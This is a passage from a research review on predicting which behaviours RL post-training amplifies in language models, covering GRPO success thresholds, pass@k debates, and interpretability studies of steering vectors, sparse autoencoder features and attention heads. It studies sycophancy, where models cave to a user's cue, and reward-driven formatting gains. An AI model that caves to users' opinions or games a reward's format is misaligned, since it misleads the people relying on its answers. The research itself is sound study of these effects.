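| Success rate per attempt | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
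|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | 4% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 26% |
| 0.05% | 51 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 102 | 97% |

A twentyfold increase in the starting rate therefore takes a run from almost certain failure to almost certain success, but all four rates would look like zero in a sample of a few hundred attempts. In the middle of the range, one run can easily succeed while another with identical settings fails, so a single trial run is weak evidence about the next one.

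The short formula assumes that every problem has the same chance of success. If the chances differ, the forecaster has to calculate the chance that each problem's group contains a success and add these up, which can change the answer a lot. Suppose the average p is still 0.0005, but all of it comes from one problem in a thousand, on which half of all attempts succeed. About 6 of the 6,400 groups will then contain a success, compared with the 51 that the short formula gives.

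This is why larger groups did worse on the same budget. With 102,400 attempts split into groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs took off, but with groups of 256 only one did. At that size the budget covers just 400 problems, about 20 of which involve a changed lock, so the hammer can win in at most about 20 groups, however many attempts each one gets. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs took off, because each repeat was a new group and gave the hammer another chance to win.

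More training also worked for the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned. With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions and four or eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The curve gives 15.1, but this is not strictly a forecast, because the researchers fitted the curve to all 400 runs, apparently including these 20. The result does show that, at least in this world, no fixed barrier caused the earlier failures. Learning the switch took longer than the usual budget allowed, and how long it took depended partly on luck. For a switch ten times rarer still, the researchers estimate that a run would need about 40 times the usual budget to have an even chance of learning it.

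The count also uses the value of p from before training, but p can grow during the run, especially on problems the model sees repeatedly. With the number of groups held constant, six of ten runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each problem 32 times. The count predicts about six in both cases. Restarting from the base model loses this progress. When the researchers split one budget into eight fresh starts, only three of ten seeds took off in at least one of them, compared with nine of ten for a single uninterrupted run.

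### Why 35 is not a universal number

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training recipe in twelve ways and repeated their main tests, for 910 runs in all. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved, but the threshold varied. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty about one and a half times as many. Dividing advantages by the group's spread raised the threshold by a similar amount, which is surprising because the division gives a lone success a larger advantage.

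They also tested whether they could predict the threshold for a recipe left out of the fit. The predictions worked for recipes that lay between others in the data but failed for those outside that range, such as recipes with lower learning rates or new model sizes. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the threshold on their own recipe, using enough training runs to see some succeed and others fail. Those runs take little compute with tiny models but a great deal with large ones.

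No run in the study used a model larger than 85 million parameters. The researchers also examined Olmo 3 7B but did not run RL on it because it could not play whole games reliably enough. In the small models, they could calculate p almost exactly from the probabilities of each permitted action. In a large model that writes free text, a forecaster has to estimate p by sampling, and at p = 0.0005 it takes about 20,000 attempts to see ten successes. Counting successful groups follows from how GRPO works and should carry over to other settings, but there is no reason to expect that the figure of 35 will.

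### Which of several common behaviours wins

When a model already produces several styles of solution often, none is too rare for RL to amplify, and the forecaster has to predict which one RL will favour. In an early controlled test, *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and known amounts of three collections of solved problems. Two of the collections, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, solve problems with code in different formats, and OpenMathInstruct2 solves them in prose, so the researchers could tell from an answer's format which collection the model was imitating.

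They then ran RL on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. In every mixture, RL amplified one format and nearly eliminated the others. One 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, and most of its accuracy gain came during that switch. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, while pass@1 was about the same.

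RL usually amplified the format that was most accurate before training, but not always, and a format's starting share was a poor predictor of whether RL would amplify it. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and RL amplified TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares stayed similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but RL amplified OpenMathInstruct1, and the final accuracy was lower. In a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections, RL amplified prose, although prose had the smallest starting share and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM.

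Putting prevalence and reward measured before training into the Beam equation would have given the wrong winner in the last two cases. The equation holds each format's advantage fixed, but a format that starts out less accurate may improve faster. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer correctly in prose. If so, the forecast needs a measure of how much each format can still improve, which accuracy at step 0 does not provide.

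RL does not always collapse onto a single style. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a model two styles for solving arithmetic puzzles. The puzzles use scrambled symbols for numbers so that the model cannot rely on familiar sums. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of a series of operations. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The model can reason forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each style is much easier on one type of problem.

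One experiment used SFT to teach versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two. All three versions scored around 80% on short problems, so average accuracy did not distinguish them. RL on longer problems then took the mixed version to at least 95%, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Within about 40 steps, the mixed version had learned to match the method to the problem.

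The share of forward reasoning after RL closely tracked the share of evaluation problems in the training set, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The change came from the choice of problems, though the overall frequencies alone could suggest that RL generally favors forward reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained on a single type of problem, which may be why one format took over almost completely. A forecaster therefore needs to know the mix of training problems as well as the model's habits.

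The difficulty of the RL training problems matters too. Before RL, the backward-only version solved 39% of long inversion problems. From this same checkpoint, RL on equally long problems raised the rate to 96%, but RL on short problems, like those used in SFT, lowered it to 26%.

### Whether RL adds abilities

These experiments suggest that RL mostly selects among things the model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue this from pass@k results in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. Given enough attempts, the base model solved more problems than the RL-trained model.

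RL can raise average pass@1 while reducing the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after RL it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model solves only A.

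With a large k, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, particularly when there are few possible answers, so a high pass@256 does not prove that it can solve the problem by reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@k improved slightly when they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32. The base model still scored higher at large k, and they left open whether much longer RL would reverse this. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

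Chess gives a clearer view because researchers can read the probability the model assigns to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and ran RL on puzzles with one correct line of play. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models, presumably because these effects partly offset each other. So even when pass@k stays flat, RL may have promoted correct moves that the model rarely chose before.

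In the chess models, pretraining loss also predicts overall performance and takes little compute to measure. Among models that went through the same later stages, those with lower loss, meaning better prediction of the next token in held-out games, tended to score higher on puzzles after RL. The rank correlation ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 and was strongest at the largest amounts of RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. But the loss is a single number, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict which behaviours will produce the higher score.

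In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give some of the best evidence that RL can build new procedures. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a given letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than the permitted 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

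On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They found that the model had come to rely on valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in pretraining. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of updates. The researchers repeated the main result with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits using steps that its SFT examples had not shown.

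Before training, a count of successful groups on the hardest problems would have been close to zero, so it would have predicted failure. But 60% of the RL problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, and the model earned most of its early rewards that way. As in the puzzle world, what the model learned on problems it could solve carried over to problems it had never solved. The count therefore has to cover the whole training set. Even then, it would have predicted that the model would improve, but not that it would invent shortcuts.

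Shortcuts emerged readily when the pretraining data contained long chains of contractions, the steps that shorten a string. They mostly failed to appear in a control run with the same proportion of contractions but fewer chains. Knowing how often each step appeared in pretraining was therefore not enough to predict what RL would build from those steps.

### Component skills without the whole solution

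Qu proposes reconciling these findings by measuring two things before RL. The first is whole-solution support, which is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution. The second is how well the model has mastered the component skills that a solution needs. If both are high, RL should amplify existing solutions. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, RL may teach it to do so, provided that some sampled attempts combine them successfully. If the model also lacks the skills, it probably needs more supervised training first. On this view, Yue and colleagues mostly describe the case where both are high.

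Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied the second in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model individual functions but withheld their combinations, and found that RL could teach it to combine the functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large model's pretraining text may already have contained similar combinations, in which case RL would only be amplifying them.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations including both. Using SFT, Qu prepared checkpoints with different mixtures of skills, measured them, and gave each the same 150 updates of GRPO. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

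| SFT examples | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | Whole problems solved before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 97% / 0% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The pre-RL rate of complete solutions separated the checkpoints that improved from those that did not. Scores on the component operations predicted improvement much less well. The checkpoint with perfect scores on both operations learned nothing. Another improved despite failing every isolated test of G, because it sometimes used G correctly within a complete solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that testing component skills improves a forecast based on complete solutions.

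Another small model, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to break the pattern. After SFT on F and G alone, it solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its success rate to 48%. After seeing this result, Qu found that the checkpoint had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so the held-out test had missed rare successes that RL could use. If each of the six problems yielded a single success, the rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, and reaching 35 successful groups in 150 updates would have taken about 5,000 attempts per update. Unless Gemma solved those six problems far more often than once each or the batches were unusually large, it started improving with many fewer successful groups than the puzzle models needed.

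The same explanation might account for some reports of RL learning combinations from scratch, since a model that never succeeds in a few thousand test attempts may still succeed a handful of times during training. Other experiments found no such learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models on chains of arithmetic problems. RL extended the model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL produced no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill, but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together.

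*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while RL on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The safest way to forecast whether RL will work is therefore to test whether the starting model can completely solve the actual training problems. Success on the separate parts is a hint that a few supervised examples could make RL work.

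### Seeding a behaviour before RL

Developers can also raise the starting rate deliberately, as Beam's developers did by including examples of abstention in SFT. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they sampled answers to factual questions from an earlier Beam checkpoint that had already gone through RL on such questions. They took examples of declining from questions that this checkpoint mostly declined and otherwise got wrong, and examples of answering from questions that it mostly answered correctly and otherwise declined. The examples therefore taught the new checkpoint to decline when the model lacked the knowledge to answer, rather than at random.

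They then chose RL questions that would produce informative groups. They scored 16 responses to each question with the planned reward and discarded the question if all 16 scored the same. They sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each, requiring at least one refusal to answer in the low-reward bands. SFT raised p, and the selection removed groups that would provide no learning signal. The selected questions made up only about 3% of the RL mixture, so the developers could not waste many of them.

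The training was meant to correct several habits, including the model's tendency to guess more when it reasoned for longer. Before RL, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After RL, the figure was 12%. The improvement also depended on the reward and the choice of questions, so this is not a controlled test of seeding.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RL alone to teach two small models to say "I don't know". This worked on multiple-choice medical questions, where Qwen-3-4B-Instruct answered 10.3% of questions wrongly under the most generous reward for abstaining, down from 32.5%. On open-ended questions, RL alone failed to reduce wrong answers, which the researchers attribute to the model saying "I don't know" too rarely for RL to reinforce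 it. Where the behaviour was common enough to reinforce, the size of the reward determined how often the models abstained. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct stopped answering the medical questions altogether.

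## Reasoning behaviours: what RL reuses inside the model

Counting successful attempts shows whether RL has something to reinforce, but not what RL changes inside the network. Reasoning is the best-studied case, because researchers can compare a base model with a version trained to reason, which shows behaviours that are rare in the base model. One is backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries another, often after writing "Wait". If training builds these behaviours from parts the base model already contains, researchers might be able to find those parts before training.

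### A direction the base model has but does not use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 300 of its reasoning traces and used GPT-4o to mark each backtrack. To compute a steering vector, they averaged the layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted the average activation across the traces. Those tokens usually fall at the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector captures something that comes before the word "Wait" and may help to cause it.

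They computed the vector twice on the same traces, once from the reasoning model's activations and once from the base model's. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Some similarity is expected, since the reasoning model began as a copy of the base model and both processed the same text.

Steering with either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not make the base model backtrack at all. The vector from the base model does not directly raise the probability of the word "wait". It seems to represent something more abstract, which triggers backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

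A base model can therefore contain a representation that it does not use. Steering the base model along this direction would not have produced backtracking, even though training later connected the direction to that behaviour, so a steering test before training can miss directions that training will use. Finding a direction is also not enough to predict what training will amplify, because a base model contains a great many directions and training will connect only some of them to new behaviour.

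This direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active through much of the reasoning text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise to the activations made the model write "wait" more often, though the increase was smaller than with the vector.

The bigger problem for predicting what RL amplifies is that DeepSeek made this reasoning model by distillation, not RL. Distillation here means SFT on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The experiment shows that SFT can reuse an existing direction, but not whether RL does the same. Ward and colleagues also needed the finished model's traces to find the vector. A forecaster could run a new base model over traces from an older reasoning model, but would still have to guess which of the resulting directions training would use.

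### Steering a base model with its trained version

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared RL with distillation directly. They hypothesised that a base model can already carry out steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that RL mainly teaches it when to use them. They tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from applying RL to the base model (the Open-Reasoner-Zero family), four came from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, came from SFT on reasoning examples followed by RL.

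For each pair, they first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types. They averaged its activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features so that each had to stand for a broad kind of reasoning step. When they retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, about 93% of the features matched between runs, so the categories were fairly stable.

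Next they trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's traces and found the positions where the two models would have chosen different tokens. They then adjusted the vectors to bring the base model's predictions at those positions closer to the reasoning model's.

Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model processes the same text. Where their next-token predictions differ, the autoencoder identifies a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model. A small extra network sets the steering strength.

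Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, was:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

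Across all sizes and three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with RL, about 10% for distilled models, and about 20% for QwQ. The distilled hybrids did worse even though more of their tokens were steered (12–24%, compared with 5–12% for the RL pairs). However, very high recovery on grade-school problems and in the smallest models raised the 76% average. For the 7B and 32B models trained with RL, the hybrids recovered only 49–60% of the gap on the two harder problem sets.

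The hybrid built from the distilled pair that Ward and colleagues studied gained essentially nothing. This agrees with their failure to make that pair's base model backtrack, and suggests that the failure may have more to do with distillation than with reasoning training in general.

Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by replacing them one at a time with random choices in two of the RL pairs, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Recovery fell to 20–28% with randomly chosen categories. The hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model when random directions replaced the trained vectors. Steering at random positions hurt performance in the smaller pair and recovered 28% of the gap in the larger one.

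These controls show that the vectors contain real information, but much of it comes from the finished model. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the finished model's choices, and during generation that model also indicates every point where the base model is about to write something different. The experiment shows that steering a base model in a few ways can make it reason much better, but it does not show that the base model has a ready-made mechanism for each kind of reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could also reflect a failure to find good vectors. Even so, the difference between RL and distillation is hard to dismiss when the base model and the procedure are the same.

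The idea that RL teaches timing also fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where RL trained the model to use the style of reasoning that suited each problem. This is not very encouraging for forecasting. A forecaster could guess the useful reasoning steps from any existing reasoning model, but RL adds the timing, which the hybrid method cannot supply until training is over.

### How much of the change is formatting

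Sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints number their features differently, so researchers cannot follow a feature through a training run by its number. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They pool activations from the starting checkpoint and all the saved RL checkpoints, train one shared autoencoder on the pool, and freeze it. Each feature then refers to the same direction throughout the run, and its drift is the change in its average activation from start to end.

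The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps. The paper calls this starting checkpoint the base model, although it had already been instruction-tuned. Of 12,288 features near the model's output, only about ten changed substantially. The features that grew responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, while those that shrank responded to objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

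The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore scored the model in two ways. Strict accuracy counts an answer only if it is correct and properly wrapped, while lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper. They also steered the starting checkpoint by adding the directions of the amplified features to its activations:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a valid wrapper |
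|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting checkpoint, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

RL more than tripled strict accuracy but barely changed lenient accuracy. The published error margins imply a test of about 120 problems, so RL produced about 15 more correct answers under strict scoring and only about four more under lenient scoring. The model mostly learned to present answers it could already find. Steering reproduced this effect, and the steered model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained one. However, the table's steering figures are for the best of four steering strengths, and strict accuracy fell to zero at the highest strength.

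No one could have used the shared dictionary to identify these features before RL, because Du and colleagues trained it partly on the RL checkpoints. A dictionary trained only on the starting checkpoint would probably contain similar features, given how little the activations changed, but it would not show which ten of the 12,288 would grow. In this case, a forecaster could have done well without any dictionary by sampling from the starting checkpoint, which often produced the right answer but rarely put it in the wrapper that the reward depended on.

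The method also somewhat favours formatting features. Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and mostly at layer 27 of 28, where activations are closely tied to the next token. They checked earlier layers too and found much less drift.

Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate improved the answers as well as their format. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and nearly every answer had a valid wrapper by the end. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from an RL-trained model cut its lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting checkpoint raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34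 from RL. The RL-trained model keeps these features active as it writes, whereas in the starting checkpoint they fade. Holding them at a constant level does not seem to reproduce that pattern, which is another sign that timing matters.

Formatting explains much less of the gain from RL in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), which used GRPO to train small instruction-tuned models to play noughts and crosses. When forced to use the required answer format, the original models chose the best move only 0.4–8.0% of the time, compared with 27–76% after RL. The result probably differs from Du and colleagues' because their starting model could already solve many of its problems, whereas these models could rarely find the best move.

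Nagar and Tan trained their autoencoders on general web text so that the features would not just reflect the game. In a middle layer of their best model, board positions differed most clearly by whose turn it was before RL, and by how far the game had progressed after RL. Distinctions based on strategy, such as whether a player must block, stayed weak. RL thus made information that the model could already read from the prompt more prominent, but it did not amplify the distinction that was most prominent at the start. The exact sizes of these shifts mean little, because they were measured in a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances.

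Feature names also need checking. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that earlier methods would select as "reasoning" features because they respond more to reasoning text than to other text. When they inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45–90% of the candidate features activated, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. A forecast that RL will strengthen a "reasoning feature" may therefore predict only that the model will use certain words more often.

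### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

Several studies find that RL changes a model's internals less than SFT does. This matters for forecasting because measurements of the base model are more likely to stay valid when training changes little of it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematical data, one with SFT and one with RL. They compared each copy with the base model using a crosscoder, an autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the relative lengths of these vectors indicate which model the feature belongs to:

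$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8, while RL produced very few.

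Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 most specific features at each of five checkpoints. Many features from the early SFT lists remained to the end, but neighbouring RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. If this turnover is real, a list of changed features from early in an RL run will soon be out of date.

However, it may be partly an artefact. RL creates few strongly specific features, so many of its top 50 may be only slightly more specific than the rest, and small fluctuations could reorder them. Shi and colleagues also trained a new crosscoder for every checkpoint, so changes in the model are harder to distinguish from changes in the dictionary.

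They then looked for features behind the gains that RL on mathematics had produced on non-mathematical questions. For example, it had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on common-sense questions from 20.1% to 50.5%, while SFT left it at 19.6%. They took questions that the RL-trained model answered correctly and the base model did not, and kept the features that were more active in the RL-trained model on all five non-mathematical tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail 14–46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5–56%.

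Random switching between answers could explain some of the second result. The base model had answered all of these questions wrongly, and most had four options, so an intervention that moved it to another option at random would correct about a third of them. In Qwen3-4B, the amplified features corrected 21–38%, which is close to that rate. The highest figure, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, is harder to explain this way. The method also cannot be used before training, because it starts from questions that RL has already taught the model to answer.

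Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, made a similar comparison with attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or SFT, and searched for the set of heads responsible for its answers before and after training. The RL-trained model kept about 68% of the original heads in its circuit, and the SFT model kept 52%. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the figures were 72.5% and 59.0%.

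The original circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of all the heads in the model, so even a random set of heads would overlap with it substantially. Given the sizes of the later circuits, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 51% for RL and 46% for SFT. RL's 68% overlap is therefore about 17 percentage points above chance, and SFT's is about 6 points above. RL still preserves more of the circuit than SFT after this correction, but the 68% figure suggests far more preservation than the evidence supports.

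Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran RL on the SFT model, yet the resulting model shared more heads with the original than the SFT model did. RL may have brought some of the original heads back into use, as the researchers suggest. The search for heads may also give noisy results, and repeating it on an unchanged model would show how much of the difference is noise.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with either SFT or GRPO and tracked its attention heads by building a circuit every 100 steps, using a method that estimates how much each connection between components affects the output. They called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original one. SFT added many emergent heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained. GRPO added few, and heads entered and left the circuit throughout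 the run, with their number rising and falling with the reward.

An emergent head is one that already existed in the original model but whose estimated influence passed a fixed threshold after training. Small changes could therefore move heads near the threshold into or out of the circuit. Park and colleagues also built the original model's circuit from answers in its own style and the trained models' circuits from reasoning traces, so some of the difference between the circuits may come from the text rather than the training.

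Their interventions had mixed effects. In the original model, they halved the strength of the heads that emerged in the first 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school problems. The model's score on the AIME competition fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or about three of the 30 problems, but its scores on two other sets of mathematics problems rose. The heads evidently affect performance without being a general-purpose reasoning circuit.

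The pattern also depends on the starting model. When Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with GRPO, many more heads emerged after step 500, spread widely over the early and middle layers. The researchers suggest that this model was weaker at mathematics and had to improve a broader range of skills. The rule that RL changes only a few heads may therefore hold mainly for models that are already good at the task.

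### Measurements available before RL

Most of these methods find the changed parts by comparing a model before and after training. A few measurements use only the starting model, so they better show what a forecast might look like.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested the simplest guess, that RL will change the components that matter most. They measured how much disrupting each head worsened the model's answers, then compared that with the change in the head's role during training. For RL the correlation was 0.022, so a head's importance beforehand gave essentially no indication of whether training would strengthen or weaken it. The comparison would not detect a tendency for important heads to change a lot if some strengthened and others weakened.

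Du and colleagues got a more promising result from prompting. A few worked examples in the prompt raised their starting model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% it reached after RL without examples. On harder problems, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. The feature changes caused by the examples had a correlation of 0.46 with those caused by RL.

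That is only a moderate correlation, but the feature changes from different RL algorithms correlate no better with one another, averaging 0.42 across the four tested. A few examples in a prompt predicted the effect of RL about as well as a full run with a different algorithm did, and the effect of examples can be measured before training. The remaining obstacle to predicting RL's effect in advance is that the dictionary's training data included the RL checkpoints, so the comparison needs repeating with a dictionary trained only on the starting model.

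*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tries to isolate what RL changes by training steering vectors with an objective similar to GRPO's, then tracing how they affect the model's words and circuits. Researchers generally think such vectors strengthen existing computations, so the gain from a trained vector suggests how much RL could achieve by amplification alone. Because the vector has few parameters, training it might preview a larger run using less compute, but it still requires some RL.

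*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to identifying the relevant internals in advance. The researchers studied Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering in thinking mode but answer immediately in direct mode, where the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. They ran GRPO in direct mode and asked whether the models were learning new ways to solve problems or drifting back towards thinking mode.

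To measure this, they had the original model read the same text with each kind of prompt and subtracted the average activations. The resulting vector $v$ points from direct mode to thinking mode. If RL changes the average activations in direct mode by $\delta$, the share of the distance covered along this direction is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

In the 8-billion-parameter model, α reached 0.56, and accuracy on AIME problems in direct mode rose from 17% to 43%. The same model scored 74% in thinking mode before this training. α was lower in the smaller models, at 0.40 and 0.21. RL also moved the largest model's activations about as far in other directions, so the vector describes only part of the change.

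Zhu and colleagues then tested whether this part mattered. Using only the original model and 128 training prompts, they identified eight directions at each layer that best separated the two modes. As the RL-trained model wrote its answers, they reset its activations along these directions to the original model's values. This removed 75% of its gain in accuracy. Giving the original model the RL-trained model's values along these directions produced a considerable fraction of the gain.

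They also scaled up the change RL had made to the weights. In direct mode, the altered model began to write the marker that closes a reasoning block, although it had never opened one. Its accuracy rose to 72%, close to the original model's accuracy in thinking mode but never above it. The researchers traced the shift to a small set of attention heads that attend to the empty reasoning block and keep the model in direct mode. These heads work somewhat like the ones that pick up a user's hint in sycophancy.

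A forecaster could have computed the vector, the eight directions and the heads before RL. They could also use the GRPO signal to predict the direction of change. Among answers to the same question, those with higher advantages looked more like thinking-mode text, and an update based on them moved the model towards thinking mode. In the terms of the Beam equation, resemblance to thinking mode had a positive selective advantage, which a forecaster could estimate from a few hundred scored answers at step 0.

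Zhu and colleagues ran these tests after training, however, and their starting checkpoint was unusually convenient. Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason at length and given it a switch between thinking and direct modes, so the researchers knew which contrast to measure. A base model has no such switch. Even in Qwen3, the forecast may not need internal evidence. Thinking-mode answers are several times longer than direct ones, so a forecaster might have predicted the same drift by checking whether longer answers earned more reward.

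## Sycophancy and the attention heads that follow cues

Zhu and colleagues knew which heads to look for because Qwen3 came with two modes to compare. Researchers can make a similar comparison for sycophancy in almost any model by asking the same question with and without a user's opinion. Gupta and colleagues did this at successive stages of training and traced much of the opinion's effect to a small group of attention heads.

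Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the air, with nitrogen as option A and oxygen as option B. Without a hint, it gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.10. The user then adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues call this hint a cue, which is text that points to an option without giving evidence for it. If A falls to 0.35 and B rises to 0.55, the model switches its answer to B, which they call caving. Susceptibility is the rise in the cued option's probability, here 0.45. If B had risen only to 0.30, with A still higher, the model would not have caved, but its susceptibility would still have been 0.20.

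### What base models already do

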